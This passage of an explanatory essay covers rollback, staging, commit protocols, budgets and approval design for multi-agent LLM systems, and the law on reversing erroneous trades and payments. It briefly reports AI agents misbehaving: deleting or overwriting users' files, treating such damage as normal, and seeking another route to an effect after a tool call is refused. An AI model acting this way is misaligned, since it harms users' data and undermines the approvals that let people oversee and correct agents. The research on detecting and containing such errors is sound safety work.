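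RAC takes the inputs for an undo from the log. To cancel a flight, for example, it needs the confirmation number that the booking tool returned. A developer can specify where to find that number, or a language model can pick it out from the earlier inputs and results. In most of their tests, Perera and colleagues had the model find both the tools and the inputs, so the fixed program still relied on the model's judgement.

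If the first attempt succeeded and only its confirmation was lost, the first retry could create a duplicate booking. The log would show the first attempt as failed, so the rollback, which is designed for completed actions, might leave the first booking in place. Registering the compensation before the call, as Temporal recommends, would reduce this risk.

If a compensation fails, RAC stops the rollback and reports the error to the user, whereas Temporal advises programs to continue rolling back. Stopping may leave several unrelated bookings in place.

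### How the designs compared

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with two versions of an ordinary agent built with the toolkit LangGraph, one with no special instructions for recovery and one with instructions and examples. Each system ran each planning task three times.

The first five planning tasks described the possible failures in advance. Every system completed nearly all of these tasks, but SagaLLM usually needed far more time and text. On one task, SagaLLM took 579 seconds and made 137 compensations, while RAC took 15 seconds and made none. However, one table lists three successes out of three for RAC on this task, and another lists one.

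The next three tasks had failures that the instructions didn't mention. In two of them, the agent had to schedule jobs on machines that broke down temporarily or permanently. In the third, it had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. The table shows the number of successes in three runs.

| Task | Model | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
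|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdowns | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Group booking | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Temporary breakdowns | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Group booking | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group booking is the closest to a real undo, and its results are weak. With Gemini, RAC succeeded only once more than SagaLLM. If both systems had a 50% chance of success on each run, their success counts over three runs each would still differ by at least one about 69% of the time. With GPT-5.4, which was meant to reason better, every system failed all three runs. Perera and colleagues blame hallucinations for such declines but call for more results before drawing firm conclusions. Newer models have since replaced both.

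RAC did not always use fewer tokens either. On the group booking with Gemini, it used about twice as many as SagaLLM. The results also list 15 compensations for RAC, although the task needed only two cancellations. The agent may have kept making new bookings after each rollback, which RAC then had to cancel.

SagaLLM had more trouble with permanent breakdowns. In an extra test without limits on time or text, it planned ten times and made about 34,000 needless compensations before stopping. Each failure took the work outside the current plan, so the system replanned and hit the same broken machine again. In a simulation this only wastes time, but with real suppliers it could mean thousands of orders and cancellations. Limiting the number of compensations would be a sensible safeguard for any such system.

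The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM. Perera and colleagues could not get its published code to run, and its creators, Chang and Geng, did not reply to them. Perera's team therefore filled in a missing part, changed the prompts and fixed errors in the programs that SagaLLM generated. The results are for this repaired version, which may differ from the original. Perera's team also designed the three tasks with unexpected failures.

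A larger customer-service test gives a clearer reason to use RAC. In telephone support, RAC completed 99% of cases itself, while SagaLLM completed only 2%. Their success rates were nearly equal, at 99% for RAC and 100% for SagaLLM, because handing the customer to a person also counted as a success. RAC's agents finished more work, but the test doesn't show that they were better at undoing it.

### Tools with no known inverse

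If RAC can't find a tool that reverses an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless actions, such as printing text on a screen, have no inverse. Stopping with an error each time would make the system unusable.

The rule is risky for emails, shipments and disclosed data, which are among the hardest effects to reverse, because RAC could skip them and still finish its rollback without an error. A safer rule would have developers mark harmless tools and would list every other action without an inverse as residue for a person to review. Perera and colleagues suggest letting users decide how to handle these cases, but they have not tried it. *Cordon* explicitly limits database-like rollback to local state and sends released effects to compensation or audit.

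RAC also reverses everything in the log and cannot limit the rollback to affected actions. In the stock-count example, no tool call failed, so RAC would probably not have started a rollback. A developer could add a check for incorrect data, such as a count that doesn't match the delivery note. But if that check triggered a rollback after the other agents had acted, the rollback would cancel all 300 orders and remove the catalogue agent's correction. It would also skip the 300 emails unless RAC had a tool for correcting them.

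RAC's rollback might not reach all of those actions either. RAC keeps a log for each agent, and the published steps don't specify how a rollback in the intake agent's log would find the sales agent's orders.

### Agents that write their own recovery programs

Sometimes an action has no ready-made inverse, so the agent has to write one. *EvoUndo* examines this for agents that change their own set-up, including their instructions, tools and settings. Suppose an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. It can reverse this only if it saved the old value. If the setting didn't exist before, the inverse has to delete it instead.

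The researchers had a language model write a change and a recovery program for each of 600 tasks. They then ran each change and its recovery from many different starting points. To pass, the recovery had to restore the earlier state in at least 19 of 20 unseen cases in each of two groups. Of the 600 changes, 122 did not improve the agent enough, and 281 improved it and passed the recovery test. The other 197 improved the agent but failed the recovery test, so an agent that kept every helpful change would have kept changes it could not reliably undo.

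The researchers first tried ordinary repair, telling the model what had gone wrong and giving it up to four attempts, but this fixed none of the 197 cases. The main obstacle was the set of operations available for writing recovery programs. The basic set could restore a setting, for example, but could not put an item back in the right place in an ordered list.

To separate this problem from the model's mistakes, the researchers wrote a program that built recoveries automatically, using information the model didn't have. It could repair 48 of the 197 failures with the basic operations and another 143 with a richer set. With the richer set, the language model repaired 142 of those 143, and 180 of the 197 overall. A detailed report of what remained wrong also helped with the 48 simpler failures, and the model repaired 38 of them using only the basic operations.

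The size of the gain depends on the model. The results above all came from gpt-oss-120b. In a smaller test with Qwen3.8-27B, the richer operations raised the repair rate for the corresponding group by only 37.5 percentage points.

The choice of operations would also matter in the shop. If the only recovery tool restored a saved stock figure, even an agent with a better model could set the count back to zero but could not subtract the error of 1,080 while keeping the effect of later orders.

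However, stricter testing can also reduce the number of changes rescued. In a further 300 tasks, the researchers increased the number of practice states from 2 to 20. The share of faulty recoveries that were wrongly accepted fell from 16.8% to zero, but the share of changes rescued also fell, from 49.7% to 35.0%. Some of the rejected recoveries would have passed the final test. Whether stricter testing is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failed undo would cause.

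### Removing one change and keeping a later one

*EvoUndo* also includes a test that is closer to undoing shared work. The researchers made one change to an agent's set-up, then a second, valid change, and tried to remove only the first. They compared the model's recovery programs with a saved copy of the whole set-up and a partial copy containing only the values that the first change had affected.

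| Method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the full copy | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore the partial copy | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run the model's recovery program | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the full copy failed every time because it erased the later change. Restoring the partial copy worked best, and the model's program never succeeded where the partial copy had failed. If a system can save exactly what an action changes, restoring those values is simpler and more reliable than having a model write a recovery program.

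Both selective methods did much worse when the later change was in the same part of the set-up, such as another item in the same ordered list. Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem with edits to the same line of a text file. Cooperating agents often change the same records, so results in shared work may be closer to these lower figures.

Even this test did not include later decisions based on the first change, like the sales agent's orders. The second change was valid on its own and had to survive, like the catalogue agent's correction. The test also covered only data inside the agent's set-up. Sah and colleagues tried EvoUndo on outside services in a restricted version that could not check whether a request had gone through and had no opposite actions to use. It recovered in 43.9% of cases, compared with 42.8% for simple retries.

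### What researchers have yet to test

Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after data was corrupted, or what resources it required. They searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so the low count is unlikely to be due to a lack of effort in searching.

Some existing tools also work only in limited settings. *AgentRewind* mentions one rollback method that needs an environment where actions can be replayed and another that works only for web browsing.

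EvoUndo, UndoBench and SecondChance, which all appeared after the June 2026 survey, report recovery rates, but most tests still begin with an artificial failure. Dokme and colleagues compared nine other recovery benchmarks and found that only two rely fully on agents' own errors. An artificial failure often produces an error message or a missing reply, either of which can prompt an agent to investigate, whereas the intake agent's wrong number produced neither.

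SecondChance uses natural errors, but a new agent takes over immediately after the mistake and works alone. CoAgent handles changes that affect several agents, but only while they are still working. The experiments in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* reveal a fault after a run has ended, but they repair one agent's work. None of these tests has several agents act on a mistake that is revealed only after they have finished.

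Such a test could follow the stock-count example. The agents would accept orders, send emails and contact suppliers, and the next day someone would report that the stock count was wrong. The test would check whether the recovery keeps the 120 good orders, deals with the other 180, corrects the planning note and sends no correction twice. It would also need to check the agents after they resume work, because *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents (2026)* warns that an agent restored to an earlier state can conflict with its peers.

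## When should an action be held back instead of undone?

It makes sense to hold back an action if undoing it would be hard, if waiting would do little harm, and if something during the wait could reveal a mistake. An agent can cancel an email by deleting it from the queue, but no compensating action can unsend it once it leaves. Holding the email for an hour achieves nothing if nobody checks its facts during that hour.

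*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should require beforehand. Mistakes with files show why. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with known outcomes, 23% caused total loss and another 17% caused partial loss.

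The delays that solve the output commit problem guard only against crashes. Agents also need time to find errors.

### Staging changes

*Staging* keeps an agent's changes separate until someone accepts them. The agent sees its own changes and can keep working, while everyone else sees the old state. Zhong's team built YoloFS, a file system that works this way. When the agent finishes, the user reviews the changed files and either commits or discards them, and the agent can't commit them itself. After each command, YoloFS also shows the agent which files changed and saves a snapshot it can return to.

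In tests of YoloFS, Claude Code was given 11 routine jobs, such as formatting code, with hidden side effects that deleted or overwrote files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, as when a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original. Those changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. But a program stood in for the user, so the tests don't show how often a person would notice what the agent had missed.

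Staging file changes doesn't protect secrets, because discarding the changes can't remove a password from the context of an agent that has read it. YoloFS can therefore ask the user before an agent opens a sensitive file.

*Cordon* adds an *outbox* that holds messages until the system has checked the whole task. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but together they may disclose the key. Cordon records which earlier results went into the message, so it can stop the message before release. In 45 risky workflows, an ordinary agent caused the harmful effect every time. Adaptations of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows were designed around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so this is weak evidence of how well it would stop other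 mistakes.

Staging a change also lets a system compare what an agent did with what someone approved. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an approved change to an invoice triggers a database rule that automatically makes a second, unapproved change. The system rejects both before they commit and saves the rejection, so that later agents don't act as if the change had succeeded. The comparison covers the type of operation, the table and the number of writes. The intake agent's entry would probably pass, because all three are the same whether it writes 1,200 or 120 in the row.

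### Undo windows

An *undo window* is the time in which someone can still cancel an action. Some services delay the action, like an email program that waits 30 seconds before sending. Others act at once but allow cancellation until a deadline, like a hotel that refunds bookings cancelled early. Delaying the action is safer because nobody outside sees it if someone cancels in time.

*NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that accepts ordinary language, proposes that services report these windows to agents. Each response would include an *undo context* with any time limit and the information needed to reverse the action. A service that calls others would pass on the earliest deadline. For example, a travel service that books a flight cancellable for 24 hours and a hotel cancellable for 48 would report 24 hours.

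This works for services that call one another, but cooperating agents often just read the same record. The intake agent can't report the deadline for a supplier order that another agent will cancel an hour later. The intake agent's own entry may still be easy to change after that deadline has passed.

### Branches of data

A *branch* is a separate version of a database in which an agent can try things out. Many databases save space with *copy-on-write*, which shares the original data and stores only what the agent changes. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often.

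Branches can be slow. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that reads took 5 to 4,000 times longer in databases designed for branching, depending on the number of branches and how much work ran at once. Many systems also took seconds or minutes to create a branch.

Merging branches is harder than creating them. Lyu and colleagues point out that merging two agents' code line by line can produce a program that doesn't compile. Branches also wouldn't have prevented their canary fault, because the release agent could still have copied the faulty version into its own branch. Agents also can't branch a live cluster or a conversation with a customer who is waiting for an answer.

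### How Atomix decides when to commit

A system that holds actions back needs a rule for releasing them. The one in *Atomix*, published in February 2026, depends on what other agents are doing. Atomix groups related tool calls into a transaction and gives each transaction a position in a queue. It then works in four steps:

1. **Record.** A small program called an *adapter* sits between the agent and each tool. It records what the agent reads and what each call may change.
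2. **Seal.** When all the calls have returned, the coordinating program closes the transaction. If the agent tries to add another read or change, the transaction aborts.
3. **Wait.** Atomix waits for earlier transactions that touched the same resources to finish.
4. **Settle.** Atomix commits the transaction and releases what it held back, or aborts and cleans up.

A sealed transaction T can commit only when

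frontier(r) ≥ e(T), for every r in R(T)

R(T) is the set of resources that T read or might change, and e(T) is T's position in the queue. The *frontier* of a resource is the queue position that the resource has reached. The coordinating program can advance the frontier to a given position only after every earlier transaction that touches the resource has finished.

Suppose transaction 7 is changing the address on an order, and transaction 9 is set to email the customer about the same order. The order's frontier can't reach 9 until transaction 7 commits or aborts, so the email waits. If transaction 7 changes something that transaction 9 has already read, transaction 9 aborts and retries with the new data. Transaction 8, which concerns a different order, delays neither of them.

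Atomix treats effects differently while a transaction is open:

| Effect | While the agent works | At commit | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a refundable booking | Atomix runs the call at once | The result becomes final | Atomix runs a compensation |
| Bufferable, such as a local file change | Atomix stores the change and reports it as staged | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
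| Irreversible, such as an email | Atomix holds the call and reports it as queued | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

### A travel booking

In the paper's main example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately, so the agent receives real confirmation numbers, but it holds the email. If everything succeeds, Atomix seals the transaction, waits its turn and sends the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations, starting with those that depend on others, and discards the email so the traveller never receives a confirmation for a cancelled trip. The hotel may still keep a cancellation fee.

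A saga that sends its email last would also avoid a false confirmation here. Holding the email back is more useful when it comes earlier in the task, or when another agent may still be changing the same booking.

### How well it worked

One experiment compared how Atomix and six alternatives recovered from faults in 30 simulated customer-service tasks run with GPT-4.1. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a lost reply. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks without leftover or duplicate effects, compared with 0% to 7% for the alternatives.

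Replaying the work from a checkpoint did almost as well, at 53%. The difference was one task, so the two methods were statistically tied. Without faults, Atomix succeeded in six of ten tasks, which suggests that the agent's own errors caused most of its remaining failures.

The advantage also depended on the pattern of faults. When faults came in bursts and affected about 12% of calls, Atomix succeeded in 67% of tasks, compared with 60% for an agent with no protection.

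In another test, tasks failed for one of five reasons, such as a timeout, after the agent had asked to send an email. The table shows how many of the resulting 500 invalid emails went out.

| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Two older methods, with extra code to hold emails | 0 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix, with emails in the wrong class | 300 |

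In a matching test, every method sent all 500 valid emails, so Atomix didn't succeed simply by blocking everything. Because two other methods also sent no invalid emails, Atomix's success came from holding emails back rather than from its particular design. Its practical advantage was that developers needed to write only about 17 lines of code for each tool, compared with about 50 and 30 for the other two methods.

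### What Atomix depends on

Atomix protects only calls that go through its adapters, and it relies on their labels being correct. When the researchers made an adapter record too few of the resources it touched, conflicting changes got through in 66 of 200 trials. Recording too many caused no errors but made agents wait for one another unnecessarily. A developer who is unsure should therefore use broad labels and treat a doubtful effect as irreversible. Developers will often be unsure, given how often a reviewer disagreed with the classes Waghmare and Sufi assigned.

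Outsiders can see reversible effects before the transaction commits, so a booking that Atomix later cancels may already have kept another guest from booking the last room. Atomix also can't release two irreversible effects as a unit. If it sends an email and the payment that follows keeps failing, it can only record that the email went out and the payment didn't.

More importantly for the stock-count example, Atomix checks the order of transactions, not whether their contents are true. It committed invalid content in all 22 trials, and in none after the researchers added a content check before commit. Without such a check, Atomix would commit the 1,200 units, as would a database with a strict schedule, and the hold would only delay the false confirmations.

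### What waiting costs

Atomix's own processing takes a few millionths of a second per step, but waiting for another agent can take much longer. If an agent hangs, every transaction behind it on the same resource waits until the coordinating program gives up on that agent.

Approval adds to the delay. In the tests of *Cordon*, the average task took 25.6 seconds without protection and 31.4 seconds when Cordon requested approval and always received it. Always refusing reduced the average to 23.6 seconds, because risky tasks ended early. These tests used fixed approval policies, so the averages don't include the wait for a human approver, which would be far longer than six seconds if that person were away.

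While an action is held back, the agent has to continue with a provisional result. This works for a confirmation email but not for a question whose answer the agent needs before it can go on. Other agents may mistake a queued action for a completed one, so shared records need to show which actions are still queued.

Delay can cause harm too. A held order may miss the supplier's deadline, and a held safety warning may reach customers after they have used the product.

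A hold helps only if someone notices the error before the action is released. Zhong and colleagues found that, where the timing was known, affected users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, later in 10%, and never in the rest. Short holds might therefore prevent much of the damage to files. But people rarely report harm they haven't noticed, so the true share of late discoveries may be higher.

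### Why frequent approval fails

The simplest way to hold back an action is to wait for a person to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

In a controlled study, partway through a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each received a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

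Anthropic was making that automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment and had less to lose than people working on their own databases. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that each unnecessary request makes the next one less useful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

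According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often leave users to choose between frequent requests and an automated reviewer they can barely control.

Asking people fewer, broader questions may work better. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject some plans out of preference rather than because they found an error, but the higher rate suggests that they read plans more carefully. Systems can also let agents act freely inside a *sandbox*, an isolated area with limited access. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%.

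Better targeting doesn't always reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that considered an action's exposure to outsiders. In recorded runs, it covered more of the actions that needed approval but also slightly increased the number of requests during harmless work.

The request must also include the information a person needs to judge the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action and asking for extra confirmation if not. That would help with a deletion, but someone asked to approve "Send confirmation for order 212" still couldn't tell that the stock figure was wrong. They would need to see the stock entry of 1,200 next to a delivery note for 10 cases of 12.

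Refusing one tool call may not prevent its effect, because agents often look for another way to achieve it. If a shop stops its purchasing agent from cancelling an order on the supplier's website, the agent may email the supplier instead. So the hold should cover every way of cancelling the order.

### Budgets for delegated spending

A budget limits how much agents can do before someone has to approve more. It can cover money or a number of actions, such as 20 changes to a live system. But agents that share a budget can exceed it even if each follows the rules. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give this example:

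1. A coordinator may make two payments. It allocates one to worker A and one to worker B.
2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
4. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and reclaims its allowance.
5. B spends the reclaimed allowance, and then A's payment goes through.

The workers have now made three payments on a budget for two. To prevent this, each worker has to reserve the largest possible charge before sending a request, and the money stays reserved while the outcome is uncertain. Trusted evidence of success turns the reservation into spending, and proof that nothing happened releases it. If nobody can ever establish the outcome, the system writes the allowance off. A timeout alone never releases it. At every moment,

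available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = total budget

When workers lose contact with each other, each can spend only from an allowance reserved for it. If two workers shared the last €100, neither could tell whether the other had already spent it. Separate allowances are safe but inefficient, because one worker may run out of money while another has plenty left.

Zhu and Wang prove that the budget holds if every payment passes through a gateway that enforces these rules and if the evidence of each outcome is genuine. They checked the design with formal models and with small database experiments that included crashes, not in a working business. The method doesn't check whether a payment is sensible or reverse a bad one.

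A budget also helps before anyone knows that something is wrong. If the sales agent could have confirmed only 50 orders against an unchecked delivery, the wrong stock figure would have led to 50 confirmed orders, and the shop could have filled them all.

### What to hold in the stock-count example

A sensible policy would hold the effects that depend on the delivery until a person or a simple program has compared the stock entry with the delivery note, which should take minutes.

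| Effect | What to do | When to release it | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock entry | Record it, but mark it as unchecked | When it matches the delivery note | The shop can't promise all its stock |
| Orders | Confirm up to 50 and mark the rest as received | When the stock entry passes, up to the number of units available | Some customers wait for an answer |
| Confirmation emails | Hold each one until the shop confirms its order, but acknowledge receipt at once | When the shop confirms the order | Customers are briefly unsure |
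| Cancelling the supplier order | Hold it and ask a person | After the check, and before the last date for free cancellation | Nothing until that date |
| "Overstocked" note | Save it as provisional, with a link to the stock entry | When the stock entry passes | Other agents have to read the mark |
| Product description | Publish it at once | No hold | None |

Cancelling the supplier order should be held back longest. The shop can cancel for free until the deadline, and it may learn more in the meantime. If the last free day arrives before the check is complete, an employee should count the stock on the shelf before anyone cancels.

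The value of a check depends on how often it finds a mistake. Suppose one delivery in 200 has a serious entry error, and clearing up afterwards costs €2,000. A check that catches every such error is worth up to €10 per delivery. Comparing two numbers automatically costs much less, but counting every shelf by hand may cost more. The shop could therefore compare every entry automatically and ask an employee to count only when the numbers disagree.

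Here, the program would compare 1,200 with 10 × 12 and stop the entry. If the supplier had printed the wrong quantity on the delivery note, the entry would pass, and the shop would release the emails and then have to compensate for the false confirmations.

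## Who may order an unwinding, and who bears what cannot be undone?

An organisation can correct its own records whenever it likes, but it usually can't reverse a deal with someone else unless the other side agrees or a contract or law allows it. Without this limit, the loss could fall on someone who made no mistake. If the shop in the stock-count example could unilaterally void its cancellation of the 500 units, a supplier that had already resold them would have to break its promise to the new buyer.

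Some organisations can reverse a deal without asking either party. A bank or an exchange keeps both sides' accounts, so it can restore the old balances by editing its own database, though it may have no right to do so.

### A reversal that broke a contract

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned a chain of errors much like a compounded action, although the programs involved were ordinary trading software:

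1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program stopped placing orders. No alert went out, because the alerts were off.
2. The program had been the exchange's main source of standing offers to buy and sell, so the list of open offers shrank over the next six days.
3. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated from the short list that two customers could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best price available.
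4. Software belonging to a trading firm, B2C2, also found too few offers to work out a price. It fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04.

The programs made 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. One of the two customers owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange sold 3,000 on its behalf because the software didn't check the balance. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and restored everyone's balances, but by then B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges.

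B2C2 sued, and four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract. Quoine's user agreement described a filled order as "irreversible", and the majority found that this bound Quoine as well as its customers. Quoine relied on a risk statement on its website warning that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but it had posted the statement without telling users that it changed their contract. The majority added that the warning covered only prices the system had calculated wrongly, and these programs had traded at the prices their designers intended. They also refused to read an unwritten right of cancellation into an agreement that ruled cancellation out.

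A clear term that users knew about might therefore have protected Quoine. Instead, its reversal of the trades made it liable to B2C2. The trial judge had declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much that doing so would cause Quoine substantial hardship. That left B2C2 with a claim for damages, to be settled separately.

### Mistakes between programs

Quoine also argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had traded by mistake. In Singapore, if one side makes a mistake and the other side actually knows of it, the contract is void, meaning it never existed. If the other side only should have known, but behaved unconscionably, a court can set the contract aside under *equity*, a body of law that softens strict rules for the sake of fairness.

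A mistake makes a contract void only if it concerns one of the contract's terms, not just an assumption behind it. The judges cited a Victorian case about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats, thinking they were old. Even if the seller knew that, the sale would stand unless he also knew that the trainer believed old oats were a term of the contract. The majority in Quoine's case decided that the two customers' mistake was an assumption that the exchange would work properly.

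The judges then had to decide whose knowledge mattered, since no person had watched the trades. B2C2's software was *deterministic*, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the majority looked at what its programmer knew. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of that. Anything he learned before the trades would also count, so a firm can't discover a fault and leave its program running to profit from it.

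The programmer, B2C2's director Maxime Boonen, had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. He learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. The contracts were therefore valid, so Quoine's argument that B2C2 had been unjustly enriched also failed.

### The dissent

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the reversal because a reasonable trader who learned what had happened would have thought that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using them shouldn't bind people to the results of an obvious malfunction. He also didn't think Quoine's carelessness should settle the matter, since a digger cutting a cable could have caused the same trades.

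Mance would have treated the contracts as cancellable instead of void from the start, because a program may resell what it bought before anyone notices the error. Under that approach, a court could refuse to cancel a contract if an innocent buyer now owned the goods. Mance noted B2C2's resales, but nobody had argued that the resales should prevent the reversal.

Mance's approach suits compounded actions better because it takes account of what others have done since the mistake, but the majority's is more predictable. A price 250 times too high is plainly an error, but traders could argue at length about whether one 20% too high was. Businesses whose agents deal with each other can also easily avoid the majority's result by agreeing in advance when either side may cancel.

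Neither opinion settles what happens when the program is a language model. Its developer hasn't decided in advance how it will respond to an absurd price, so a court would learn little from the developer's intentions. An agent might even write in its log that an offer looks like a mistake and then accept it. It is unclear whether the company running the agent would then count as knowing about the mistake. The trial judge expected the law to develop for cases where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test would be easier to apply to agents, because it doesn't depend on how the program reached its decision.

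### Rules that allow reversal

Several rules let one side reverse a transaction, each within limits. One is Section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted. The Arizona Legislature's version, *Effect of change or error*, protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's *electronic agent*, a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. If a customer types 11 instead of 1 and a shop's agent accepts the order without offering a chance to correct it, the customer can cancel the order.

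The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* requires the customer to give notice promptly after learning of the error. The model law also requires that the customer take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. A shop can avoid such claims by adding a confirmation screen.

Businesses can use another part of section 10. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the one that did can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. For example, a shop and its supplier might agree to repeat every quantity back to each other. This would catch an order for 5,000 instead of 500, but not the purchasing agent's cancellation, which was exactly what the agent meant to send.

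Stock exchanges can cancel *clearly erroneous* trades, such as those with an obvious mistake in the price or the number of shares. Under common rules that US regulators approved in 2009, a trader normally had 30 minutes to request a review. During the main trading day, the price also had to differ from a reference price, usually that of the previous trade, by at least 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% for those above $25 and up to $50, and 3% for those above $50. Exchanges have since narrowed these reviews because automatic price limits now block many such trades in advance. Quoine, which found its problem the next day, would have missed a 30-minute deadline.

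Cardholders have much longer to dispute a payment. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing an error to dispute it in writing. Errors include unauthorised charges, wrong amounts and goods that never arrived. The lender then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Card networks have separate rules for *chargebacks*, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back through the merchant's bank. The rules often allow about 120 days, and the merchant can contest the claim. It is less clear that a cardholder could dispute a bad purchase made by an agent they had authorised to buy things.

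### When the recipient has already spent the money

Someone who pays by mistake can often recover the money, but the law also protects a recipient who has relied on the payment. In England, the House of Lords recognised this defence, called *change of position*, in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991). A recipient who acted in good faith doesn't have to return any part of the money that it would now be unfair to take back.

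Suppose a shop's payment agent sends a supplier €5,000 too much. Before anyone notices, the supplier spends €2,000 on staff bonuses that it would not otherwise have paid. The supplier might have to return only €3,000, and the shop would lose the rest. If the supplier had spent the €2,000 on its usual rent, it would still owe the full €5,000, because it would have paid the rent anyway. Korth and colleagues' test for compensating transactions similarly depends on what the dependent transactions would have done without the mistake.

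The defence fails if the recipient knew of the mistake before spending the money. Mance's dissent cites an English case about a car buyer who also received a valuable registration number through the seller's mistake. The buyer knew he hadn't paid for the number and could easily have returned it, but he kept it and later gave it to his partner. He had to pay the seller what the number was worth.

| Rule | Who can use it | Main condition | Time limit |
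|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10, individual's error | A person dealing with someone else's program | The program gave no chance to correct the error | Prompt notice after learning of it |
| Section 10, agreed procedure | The party that followed the procedure | The other party would have caught the error by following it | No fixed number of days |
| Clearly erroneous trades, 2009 rules | An exchange, usually at a trader's request | An obvious error and a price far from the reference | Usually 30 minutes to ask |
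| US card billing disputes | The cardholder | An unauthorised, wrong or undelivered purchase | 60 days from the statement |
| Recovery of a mistaken payment in England | The payer | No valid contract entitles the recipient to the money | Usually six years from when the payer could have discovered the mistake |

The time limit is shortest where others build on a transaction fastest. A trader may resell shares within seconds, but a cardholder may not see a wrong charge until the monthly statement arrives. Without the change-of-position defence, recipients of mistaken payments would be exposed to claims for six years.

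### Who would pay in the stock-count example

None of these rules would help the shop much. Its customers made no error, and they had no reason to suspect that the stock figure was wrong. The figure was also an assumption behind the orders, not one of their terms. Under the majority's reasoning in Quoine's case, all 300 contracts would stand.

The shop's terms could change this. Under many online shops' terms, an order is an offer from the customer, which the shop accepts only when it dispatches the goods. If this shop has such a term and its email only acknowledged the order, it could decline the 180 orders and return the money. If the email said the shop had accepted the order, it might owe compensation as well as a refund.

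The supplier would be in a strong position too, because it received a clear cancellation and had no reason to doubt it. The shop could have negotiated a right to withdraw any cancellation within, say, 24 hours. The supplier would then have to keep the 500 units for a day before reselling them, and might charge for this.

Some losses would probably remain with the people who suffered them. A customer who turned down the last unit at another shop might get a refund but still have to pay more elsewhere. Claiming the difference could cost more than the claim would recover.

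### Proposals for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems for voiding or undoing agents' actions, including a way for people to request a reversal. Banks already void fraudulent payments and social media companies take down posts, but many other services have no such process, and agents could greatly increase the number of requests.

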